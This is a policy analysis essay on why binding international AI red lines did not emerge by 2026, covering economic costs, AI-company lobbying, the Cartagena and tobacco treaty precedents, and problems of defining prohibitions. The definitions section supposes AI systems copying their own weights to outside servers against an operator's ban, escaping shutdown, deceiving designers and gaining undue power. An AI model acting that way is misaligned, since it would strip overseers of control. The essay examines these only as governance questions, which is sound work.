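A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not harm the civilian economy. There is no commercial market for automated launch decisions, and armed forces could still use AI for early warning or logistics as long as a human made the decision to launch. A ban might disadvantage nuclear-armed governments that fear a first strike would kill their leaders, since automatic retaliation might deter such an attack. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose in the 1980s. But that disadvantage is military, and the United States and China had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI's economic value cannot explain why they did not turn that position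 into a treaty.

A ban on releasing models that give serious help with biological weapons would cost more, though hardly anyone would miss the forbidden use. Developers would have to pay for tests and accept delays. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download would lose the most, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can filter its answers. These companies might have to remove dangerous knowledge during training or withhold the model.

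Biologists would also lose some access to AI help, because vaccine research draws on much of the same knowledge as weapons work. Suppose one in 10,000 questions about biology is dangerous, and a filter stops all of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million questions, it would block 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers could reduce this loss by giving verified laboratories fuller access. The overall loss would also depend on how much help counts as "serious", but it would be limited to one field and one way of publishing models, and a government could estimate it in advance.

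A cap on training the largest models is different because it would slow the continuous improvement that helps to make AI a general-purpose technology. AI companies would lose the better products they hope to sell, and chip makers would lose much of their expected growth. Cloud companies might not get the demand they built data centres to meet. The United States would lose part of an investment boom, and shareholders would lose wealth that, according to The National Memo, supports much of American consumer spending. Users in every industry would wait longer for better models.

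Nobody can say how much that wait would cost. If better models would have added half a percentage point to growth each year, output after a three-year cap would be about 1.5% lower than it would have been without the cap. If they would have added three points, it would be about 8.5% lower. Both rates are hypothetical, and economists have no agreed way to choose between them.

Even so, a cap would cost much less than AI as a whole is worth. Existing models would stay in use, and most firms have barely begun to reorganise around them. Better algorithms would weaken a cap as a safety measure, but they would also lower its economic cost.

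Companies might even save money if their competitors had to stop as well. Some investors doubted the returns on AI spending, though that is not the same as supporting a legal limit. In a November survey by Bank of America, only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

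### The Cartagena Protocol

States have concluded a binding treaty on a valuable new technology before, despite resistance from the countries that sold it. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a supplement to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms. The area planted with genetically modified crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, while states were negotiating the protocol (Falkner (2000), in *Regulating biotech trade*).

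Governments ordered negotiations in November 1995. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, when six exporting countries known as the Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) would accept only a narrow treaty that was subordinate to world trade law. The European Union and most developing countries wanted a broader one. The United States led the exporters, and its delegation held that "no deal is better than a bad one". It could attend only as an observer because it had never ratified the 1992 convention.

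The Colombian environment minister, Juan Mayr, revived the talks by having two spokespeople from each of five blocs negotiate at a round table. He drew coloured stuffed animals from a bag to decide who spoke first, according to IISD's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000). Mayr put off the dispute over trade law until the blocs had made progress on other issues.

The final dispute, in Montreal, was about labels on bulk crop shipments. The exporters would accept only a statement that a shipment "may contain" modified organisms. By the last night every other bloc had agreed, and the developing countries' chief spokesman told his group that without this clause there would be no Protocol (SUNS, a trade news service, 2000). Delegates adopted the text at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January 2000, just over four years after the mandate.

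The core of the treaty is a consent procedure. Before first shipping a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed, the exporter must supply information and wait for the importing country's approval. That country may refuse even if the science is uncertain. Negotiators dropped many other proposals.

| Subject | What supporters of a broad treaty wanted | What the Protocol provides |
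| --- | --- | --- |
| Crops shipped as food or feed, or for processing | The same consent procedure as for seed | No automatic consent procedure; a shared database and "may contain" labels |
| Medicines for humans | Coverage | Exempt if other international agreements or bodies deal with them |
| Foods made from modified crops, such as refined oil | Coverage | No consent procedure |
| Liability for damage | Binding rules | A promise to work on rules later |
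| World trade law | A treaty of at least equal rank | A preamble that supports both sides |

The first exemption was the most important because such crops made up the vast majority of the trade, according to *Implementing the Biosafety Protocol* (Falkner and Gupta, 2004). The treaty gave its members two years to agree on more detailed labels, but they later put off a final decision until 2012, according to the Cato Institute.

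Exporters had reasons to accept the treaty. The European Union was already restricting modified crops, so refusing to sign would not have opened its market. According to Falkner, business representatives hoped the treaty would harmonise national rules and make the trade more legitimate. Importing countries had leverage because they controlled access to their markets.

The Protocol shows that commercial value does not rule out a binding treaty. It is weaker evidence that a treaty could set red lines, because it does not ban any product and lets each country decide which products to admit.

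### What American absence cost

The Protocol took effect in September 2003 and has 173 parties. Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States, all outside it, grow 57% of the world's genetically modified crops, according to The Western Producer, a Canadian farm newspaper. The other governments had weakened the rules to satisfy the exporters, but the largest exporter, the United States, never joined. The same has so far happened with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

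The gap also mattered at the World Trade Organization, where the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European restrictions and the EU cited the Protocol to defend some of its members' national bans (ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*). According to Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of trade campaigners, the panel decided that it did not have to take the Protocol into account because the treaty was not in force for the three complaining countries. American membership might not have saved the bans, though, because the panel thought that taking another treaty into account would not have required any particular outcome (*WTO and MEAs*, 2007).

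Falkner and Gupta found that the exporters outside the treaty could object to stricter labels at the members' first meeting, in 2004, but could not veto them. This was an advantage for the countries that had joined, but two of them, Brazil and Mexico, also opposed stricter rules. Mexico was in an awkward position because its main trading partners, the United States and Canada, had not joined.

Importing countries can still apply the Protocol to American seed when it reaches their borders. A similar AI treaty could let a country refuse commercial access to a model that failed a safety test. It would give much less protection against a model that anyone can download, or one that copies itself across networks, because the harm may start in a country that never joined. American absence would therefore weaken red lines on AI behaviour more than it weakened the rules on seeds.

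### Which red lines the cost explains

The economic explanation is strongest for a cap on training, because the losses would reach every industry and nobody can say how large they could become. Rivalry with China makes those losses harder to accept, but a cap would be expensive even for a country without rivals. The economic explanation also accounts for part of the resistance to limits on downloadable models, especially in countries that depend on such models for cheap access to AI.

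AI's economic value does not explain the lack of a binding ban on AI control of nuclear launch. It explains very little of the lack of a ban on models that copy themselves without permission, since customers do not pay for that. A ban on mass surveillance would cost the economy little beyond some suppliers' government contracts. Autonomous weapons are worth a good deal to armies and arms manufacturers, but banning them would not affect civilian uses of AI.

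A government could still refuse a ban that would cost its economy little, for fear that costlier bans would follow. Once an institution exists to enforce one red line, its members may ask it to enforce more. This fear has some basis, since importing countries pushed for stricter labels at the first meeting under the Cartagena Protocol. But under the ordinary law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Negotiators could also write a treaty with a single prohibition and give its members no power to add others.

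The Global Call for AI Red Lines made the fear of economic cost harder to dispel because it named no particular red lines. A finance ministry could have estimated the cost of a ban on self-copying models, but not of "red lines for AI", which might have meant anything from a rule about nuclear launch to a limit on training.

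## The influence of AI companies

Companies that a ban would seriously harm may persuade governments to refuse it, even if it would do little harm to the country as a whole. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on American and European politics in 2025 and 2026, but most of the documented effort concerned domestic law. The companies also disagreed about binding rules. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused.

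The argument that companies prevented an agreement has three premises:

1. AI companies opposed binding international limits.
2. They had access to the governments whose consent mattered most.
3. Those governments changed their position as a result.

A company's fight against a state law does not show that it opposed an international agreement, because the same company might accept a federal or international rule. Meetings and appointments can show that companies had access to government. Proof of influence requires that a government changed its position after companies asked, with no better explanation for the change. Spending totals cannot provide that proof. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that declared spending does not prove that the money changed a decision, and that a bill's appearance in a filing does not reveal which side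 the company took.

The evidence of company influence is weaker for AI red lines than for the tobacco negotiations. In 2001 Henry Waxman, a member of the US Congress, compared the changes that Philip Morris wanted in the draft tobacco convention with the positions of American negotiators. He found that the negotiators had pressed for nearly all of the deletions the company had requested. No comparable document has emerged for AI red lines, and there was no draft treaty for companies to mark up.

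### Spending in Washington and Brussels

Companies report their federal lobbying to Congress every quarter, and political committees report what they raise and spend. The federal lobbying figures below come from Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) for the first half of the year and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) for the third quarter. The election figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The Brussels figures come from two watchdog groups' analysis of company declarations, reported in Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025).

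| Activity | Who | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal lobbying, January–September 2026 | Nvidia | $6.04 million | Infobae |
| US federal lobbying, January–September 2026 | Anthropic | $5.64 million | Fakti, Infobae |
| US federal lobbying, January–September 2026 | OpenAI | $3.75 million | Fakti, Infobae |
| US elections, for lighter rules | Leading the Future | $125 million raised | Scripps News |
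| US elections, for more oversight | Public First Action | $80 million raised, half of it from Anthropic | Scripps News |
| US state politics | Two Meta committees | $65 million planned | Los Angeles Times |
| EU lobbying, per year | Technology industry | €151 million | Kroet |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set their own quarterly record for US lobbying spending between July and September, but older technology companies had spent this much for years. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting method from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its spending can't be compared exactly with theirs.

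The subjects UA.News lists for that quarter include chip exports, children's safety, electricity costs, copyright and the testing of frontier models, but no treaty. OpenAI also contacted the State Department, which handles treaties. The filings are only weak evidence that companies did not try to influence international texts, because American law does not require them to report contacts with foreign governments and the UN keeps no comparable register.

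Technology companies are known to have lobbied on international trade agreements. The 2018 deal between the United States, Mexico and Canada limits governments' power to demand a company's source code, and the industry wanted similar clauses elsewhere. In 2023 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published emails between industry lobbyists and American trade officials, evidence that the companies had access. That October, the Biden administration withdrew its support for such clauses at the World Trade Organization despite the industry's protests.

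Annual spending on technology lobbying in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, and the number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 to 890, according to watchdog figures in Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The same watchdogs found that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). A later report put large technology companies' spending at €73 million but counted only organisations that declared at least €1 million each, according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (2026).

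The EU then loosened some of its digital rules. An analysis on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre matches the European Commission's proposals to the industry's messages, including the claim that data protection holds back AI. This match shows that companies got something they wanted, but the Trump administration was also pressing for similar changes. The AI part of the package, which took effect in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk systems but added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lobbying may have helped delay the EU's rules, but it did not prevent new bans.

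### Money in American elections

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, began work in August 2025, a month before the Global Call. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants a single federal approach to AI in place of state laws. The *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) quotes its warning that state rules would "open the door for China to win the global race". The network was opposing a bill in New York, but the same reasoning would count against a treaty.

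By 20 October 2026, the network, which opposed regulation, had spent about $34 million on federal candidates, while groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million, according to CNBC's count as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Much of the $39 million came from a single AI company.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, 39% to 35%. In November, most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races also lost, and Brockman had already withdrawn a further $25 million donation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

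The network's main effect may not show up in election results. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the network had tried to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. Voting records would not show whether a lawmaker had stayed silent for fear of a well-funded opponent.

### Access and its limits

The AI industry had access to the Trump administration. David Sacks, who served as its AI adviser, is a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios worked for the AI company Scale AI before he became Trump's science adviser. In May 2026 the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on frontier AI after Sacks, who had already left office, reportedly warned Trump that voluntary reviews of new models could lead to something stricter. Trump signed an order in June that left the reviews voluntary.

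This is probably the best evidence for the third premise, but it concerns a domestic order and, at most, a short delay. The industry also lost important fights. The government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Congress refused to bar states from regulating AI, as Fakti reports, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI.

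### How the industry split

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a request for an international framework. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development later, but did not ask them to prohibit anything.

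AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma similar to the one between countries, since a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats this as a collective action problem. A binding rule would solve it by applying to every company. A private agreement to slow down could break competition law, which helps explain why OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for companies that share safety information.

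Other companies had different interests. Nvidia would lose chip sales under a cap on training, and Meta might have to withhold some models under a ban on dangerous releases. Days before the statement, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed an open letter in favour of models that anyone can download, arguing that openness makes AI safer. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", Mark Zuckerberg said rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

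Amodei went furthest of the company heads. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block unsafe models. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a slowdown in three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down and also promised to admit evaluators. On 23 September, both men briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks, the Associated Press reported.

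Even so, Amodei's proposals differed from the Global Call's. His June essay called for a coalition of democracies that would deny advanced chips to its adversaries. It supported banning fully autonomous weapons at home but accepted a "legitimate case" for using them against foreign enemies, which a general ban would prohibit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with speed limits on self-improving AI but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited AI's benefits, his belief that developers can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

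The AI developers who asked for a slowdown had commercial interests too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Strict rules can also protect a leading company from smaller rivals. But even if the request was insincere, the response to it shows how much influence these companies had. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the slowdown and China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. If AI developers controlled American policy, the heads of the two leading ones should have got more of what they asked for. Nvidia, Meta and the investors behind Leading the Future may have had more influence, but they were asking for what Trump already wanted.

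### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. The accord describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the controls should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This provision comes close to a behaviour red line, and companies that opposed each other in July all signed the accord.

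The accord has no legal force, however. A former national security negotiator writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies only "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls. Their only outright promise is to meet regularly about standards. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more favourable, noting that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise and that voluntary standards can adapt quickly.

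Earlier pledges sometimes led to law. Biden obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023 and issued an order on reporting safety tests three months later. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 California required large developers to do so. The accord's signatories also allow for this, saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

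In the short term, though, the accord looks more like a substitute for regulation. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) contrasts it with the June order, under which the government itself could review new models. By September, as calls for regulation grew louder, Trump had endorsed "self-policing" by companies that choose their own auditors. Even if Congress made the accord law, it would bind only companies under American jurisdiction.

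### The tobacco convention

The tobacco industry was far more united against regulation than AI companies were, and it still could not prevent a treaty. In 2000 an expert committee, using company documents released through American lawsuits, reported that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization, partly through consultants who hid their ties to the industry. In 2001, during the treaty negotiations, Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco announced their own voluntary marketing standards. Governments adopted the treaty in May 2003, and more than 180 parties have joined.

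The tobacco industry weakened the text of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The convention requires a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising, but countries whose constitutions do not allow a ban may restrict advertising instead. However, negotiators also added a duty to protect health policy from the industry's interests. The United States never ratified the convention. Japan and China did, although the Japanese state owned at least half of Japan Tobacco and the Chinese state runs a tobacco monopoly.

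The tobacco treaty shows that a binding agreement is possible despite hostile companies, but tobacco was an easier case in three ways. First, decades of research had established how many people smoking kills. Second, a country that bans cigarette advertising protects its own citizens whether or not the United States joins the treaty, whereas a ban on self-copying AI depends on the few countries that host the developers. Third, AI developers know more about their models than any government does, so negotiators could hardly exclude them as health officials excluded tobacco companies.

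### Domestic policy or a treaty

The timing also counts against the claim that companies blocked a treaty. Kratsios rejected international control of AI at the Security Council in September 2025, before OpenAI had spent $1 million on lobbying in any quarter. Investors had already supported Trump, and their views may have influenced his appointments, but he was hostile to the UN long before AI became important.

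Without company lobbying and campaign money, the United States might have had stricter federal rules by December 2026, and American diplomats could have proposed those rules to other countries. Trump would probably still have opposed a UN mandate, and lobbying in Washington does not explain what China would accept. Company influence therefore seems to have been a contributing cause, mainly through its effect on American domestic policy. It probably mattered most for rules on developers, such as testing before release, and very little for rules on nuclear launch.

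United industry support could matter more once an AI treaty reached the Senate. A president seeking its approval would need the kind of help that chemical manufacturers gave the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but in 2026 AI companies could not agree on whether to slow down.

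## Whether the prohibitions could be defined

Some proposed red lines were clear enough for officials to apply to particular cases, but others, such as a ban on "loss of control", left open which cases they covered. One explanation for the lack of an agreement is that a treaty needs terms officials can apply, so even governments willing to accept red lines had nothing to sign. That claim about treaties is mostly wrong, because states have often opened negotiations, and sometimes finished them, without precise definitions.

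### Three lists of candidates

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, all about AI behaviour. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* later gave ten examples, and in 2026 they reported that the same six risk domains had come up at all of their workshops. The table shows roughly how the three lists correspond.

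| Subject | Beijing statement | Global Call examples | Workshop domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying or improving itself | Yes | Yes | Part of "loss of control" |
| Gaining undue power | Yes | No | Part of "loss of control" |
| Deceiving its designers or regulators | Yes | No | Part of "loss of control" |
| Escaping shutdown | No | Yes | Part of "loss of control" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
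| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Children's safety | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear launch | No | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | No | Yes | No |
| Posing as a human | No | Yes | No |

Self-copying, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks appear in some form on all three lists. The workshop domains omit mass surveillance, despite UNESCO's wording against it.

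The same campaign convened all the workshops, although the organisers say the six domains surfaced independently. At one workshop, held in London in December 2025, participants named seven domains, including human rights and justice, and did not fully agree on the red lines within them, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). Negotiators who agreed on a domain would also still have to agree on a rule. "Loss of control", for example, is an outcome that everyone wants to avoid, but a treaty would have to specify the conduct that leads to it.

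### Unauthorised self-copying

The Beijing statement would rule out any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Global Call's example covers systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

A scheduled backup is an easy case for a rule against AI systems copying themselves without approval. Every night, an ordinary program copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to a second server. The model does not copy itself, and a person set the schedule. If the model itself runs the backups, it does copy itself, but a sensible rule would accept approval given in advance for a routine task.

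If an engineer tells an agent to start ten copies of itself and divide a job among them, the Global Call's wording permits this. The Beijing wording requires human assistance as well as approval, so on a literal reading an agent that started the copies unaided would break the rule even though it did as it was told. An instruction to finish quickly does not give an agent explicit permission to copy itself, and permission to start ten copies does not cover fifty. Negotiators would have to decide what an approval must specify, such as the number of copies and where they may run, but this is ordinary legal drafting and needs no scientific measurement.

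If an agent copies its weights to an outside server after its operator has forbidden this, it breaks the rule under either wording, and no threshold is needed to decide the case.

The prohibitions are hard to define because both lists forbid a model's ability to copy itself as well as the act. Any model that can operate a computer can copy a file, including its own weights if it can reach them, so the ability depends as much on the developer's security as on the model. Banning the ability would require a standard test that specifies how much access the model gets, how many attempts it makes and how many successful attempts violate the ban. No such test would be needed if only the act were banned, but a copy might already be outside the developer's control by the time a violation occurred. Because a treaty cannot bind software, it would also have to specify whether a developer who took every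 reasonable precaution is still at fault.

Self-improvement is much harder to define than copying. Participants in London pointed out that companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would look arbitrary. They discussed a ban on models that update their own weights while running, which is fairly precise but would not stop a model from helping to design a stronger successor. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. The two lists therefore weaken a workable rule on copying by combining it with an unworkable rule on self-improvement.

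### Help with biological weapons

One user might ask an AI model how anthrax causes disease and get a textbook answer. Another might ask for a laboratory protocol for growing a bacterium. A third might obtain a full weapon design, from acquiring the organism to spreading it.

The Beijing statement forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This clearly covers a system that provides a full weapon design and clearly excludes one that gives a textbook answer. The Global Call's example covers systems that "facilitate the development" of such weapons, without requiring that the help be substantial, and one version from the London session covers any information that can assist malicious actors. Read strictly, both would forbid systems from teaching microbiology, which no government would accept.

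None of these wordings settles whether providing the protocol would be prohibited. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same protocol, and how much it helps depends on what the user already knows and can find elsewhere. Developers call this added help "uplift". One way to measure it is to compare how likely people are to complete a dangerous task with and without the model.

Even perfect measurements would not settle where to set the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises novices' chance of success from 1% to 4% and trained biologists' chance from 40% to 50%. The novices' chance quadruples but rises by only three percentage points, while the biologists' chance rises by ten points, or a quarter. A rule against more than doubling anyone's chance would forbid the model because of the novices, and a rule against adding more than five points would forbid it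 because of the biologists. Which rule is better depends partly on how many novices and biologists might try, and no laboratory test can establish that.

Ministers at Seoul in May 2024 promised risk thresholds meant to cover help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, found that "meaningful uplift" still lacked the numbers needed to enforce it consistently.

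### The general purpose criterion

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem, because many poisons have peaceful uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. The convention covers every toxic chemical, not just those on a list. It treats a chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, allows chlorine for water treatment but bans it in bombs.

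The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their intended use, and its lists of chemicals only determine what states must declare and inspectors may check. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, using it as a weapon was already illegal, although members did not add that family of chemicals to the lists until the following year. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans agents according to their intended use, and it never defines "biological agent".

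Several participants in London wanted to extend these conventions to AI through court rulings because they feared a new treaty would be weaker. This makes sense for deliberate misuse, because anyone who uses AI to build a biological weapon has a forbidden purpose, whether the model supplied a textbook answer or a full design.

Purpose is much less useful for judging the model itself. A general-purpose model has many peaceful uses, and a developer who releases it carelessly does not intend an attack. Inspectors can compare a factory's stock of a chemical with what its products require, but they have no similar way to tell whether a model contains more biological knowledge than its peaceful users need. The danger with self-copying is that a system does it without anyone intending it to. The criterion therefore suits red lines on use far better than red lines on behaviour.

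### Treaties without sharp definitions

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the treaty also left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The test ban treaty forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one, which has allowed disputes about very small tests. Even the chemical weapons convention left unclear whether police could use incapacitating chemicals. Its members did not rule out spraying those that act on the central nervous system until 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect.

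The cluster-munition talks are a better guide to what a mandate requires. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". They knew which kind of weapon they meant but argued until the final conference in May 2008 about which models to exempt.

Disputes over definitions have sometimes stopped a treaty. States have argued at the UN since 2000 about a general convention on terrorism, largely over whether it should cover national armies and liberation movements. They have, however, concluded narrower treaties on terrorist bombings in 1997, the financing of terrorism in 1999 and nuclear terrorism in 2005. A treaty on AI "loss of control" could stall in the same way while a treaty on unauthorised copying went ahead.

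A clear definition does not guarantee a treaty. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings, which is easy to define and which hardly any government defended. The United States and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. This is evidence that states can agree on a red line and still fail to agree on a treaty because they dispute what else to ban, although the organisers of the Global Call cite the declaration as a success.

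### The prohibited practices in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, with similar harm
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images
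- reading emotions at work or in schools
- inferring traits such as religion or political views from biometric data
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places

The ban on scraping faces is clear, because a company either collected them indiscriminately or did not. Other bans depend on judgement. Social scoring, for example, is illegal only if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the original behaviour. Some bans have exceptions, such as allowing police to use live face recognition to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack.

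The European Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines on these terms two days after the bans took effect. The EU also has regulators and a court that can settle what "significant harm" means. Under most treaties, however, each government interprets the words for itself, so vague terms make a treaty easier to sign but also to evade.

### Prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

Governments negotiating red lines would normally borrow from laws they already have. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for such laws in 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They searched laws in force, unpassed bills and guidance up to 30 July 2026, excluding defence and national security, and found 127 prohibitions.

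| Target of the prohibition | Number | Share in binding law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A use of AI | 90 | About half |
| A capability of AI | 24 | About a fifth |
| A harmful outcome | 13 | Not given |

There were roughly 45 binding bans on uses and five on capabilities. These counts measure how much governments have written, not how strict their rules are, because each section of a text usually counts once. Only one prohibition covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered offensive cyber capabilities.

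Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control, with no common threshold. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously. An Australian state's framework limits self-replication and calls for kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed in some circumstances.

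Bans on uses of AI are more common than bans on capabilities, largely because older law already covers the conduct. A country that bans images of child abuse only has to extend the ban to AI-generated ones, and its police and courts can enforce it. Bans on capabilities have no older law to build on, and they require someone to test a model before release. Countries without frontier developers also find it easier to regulate the businesses that deploy a model than the foreign company that built it.

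Problems with definitions seem to matter less. Fifteen of the 20 binding instruments in the sample impose duties without defining general-purpose AI. Precise thresholds have not led to agreement either. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whereas South Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two conditions. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would normally fall into the EU's stricter class but not into Korea's.

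Schwab and colleagues still judge that shared definitions would do more to align these countries' rules than any single new law. Their view has some merit for red lines on AI behaviour, since none of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold that a treaty could copy.

### Whether vagueness stopped the talks

Unclear terms were probably not the main obstacle, because even one of the clearest red lines did not become binding. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has hard cases, such as an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends, but the basic principle that humans must control the decision is clear. The United States and China accepted that principle in 2024 but did not go on to negotiate a treaty.

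On record, the United States objected to international control of AI, not to the wording of particular bans. The United States and China also agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents without a shared definition of an incident, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out.

China's position is harder to interpret. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists who wrote the Beijing statement presented it to them. Two months later, China attended the ministerial meetings in Seoul but did not join the agreement to work out thresholds (MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024). If vague terms had been its main concern, China would have had good reason to join, though it may have had other objections to the text or the forum.

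Governments had at least one draft to work from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared two months after the launch of the Global Call and contains a full treaty text. It presents its numerical limits as guesses for experts to revise later. The treaty goes well beyond a few red lines, so governments had other reasons to ignore it, but it shows that drafting could start before the science was settled.

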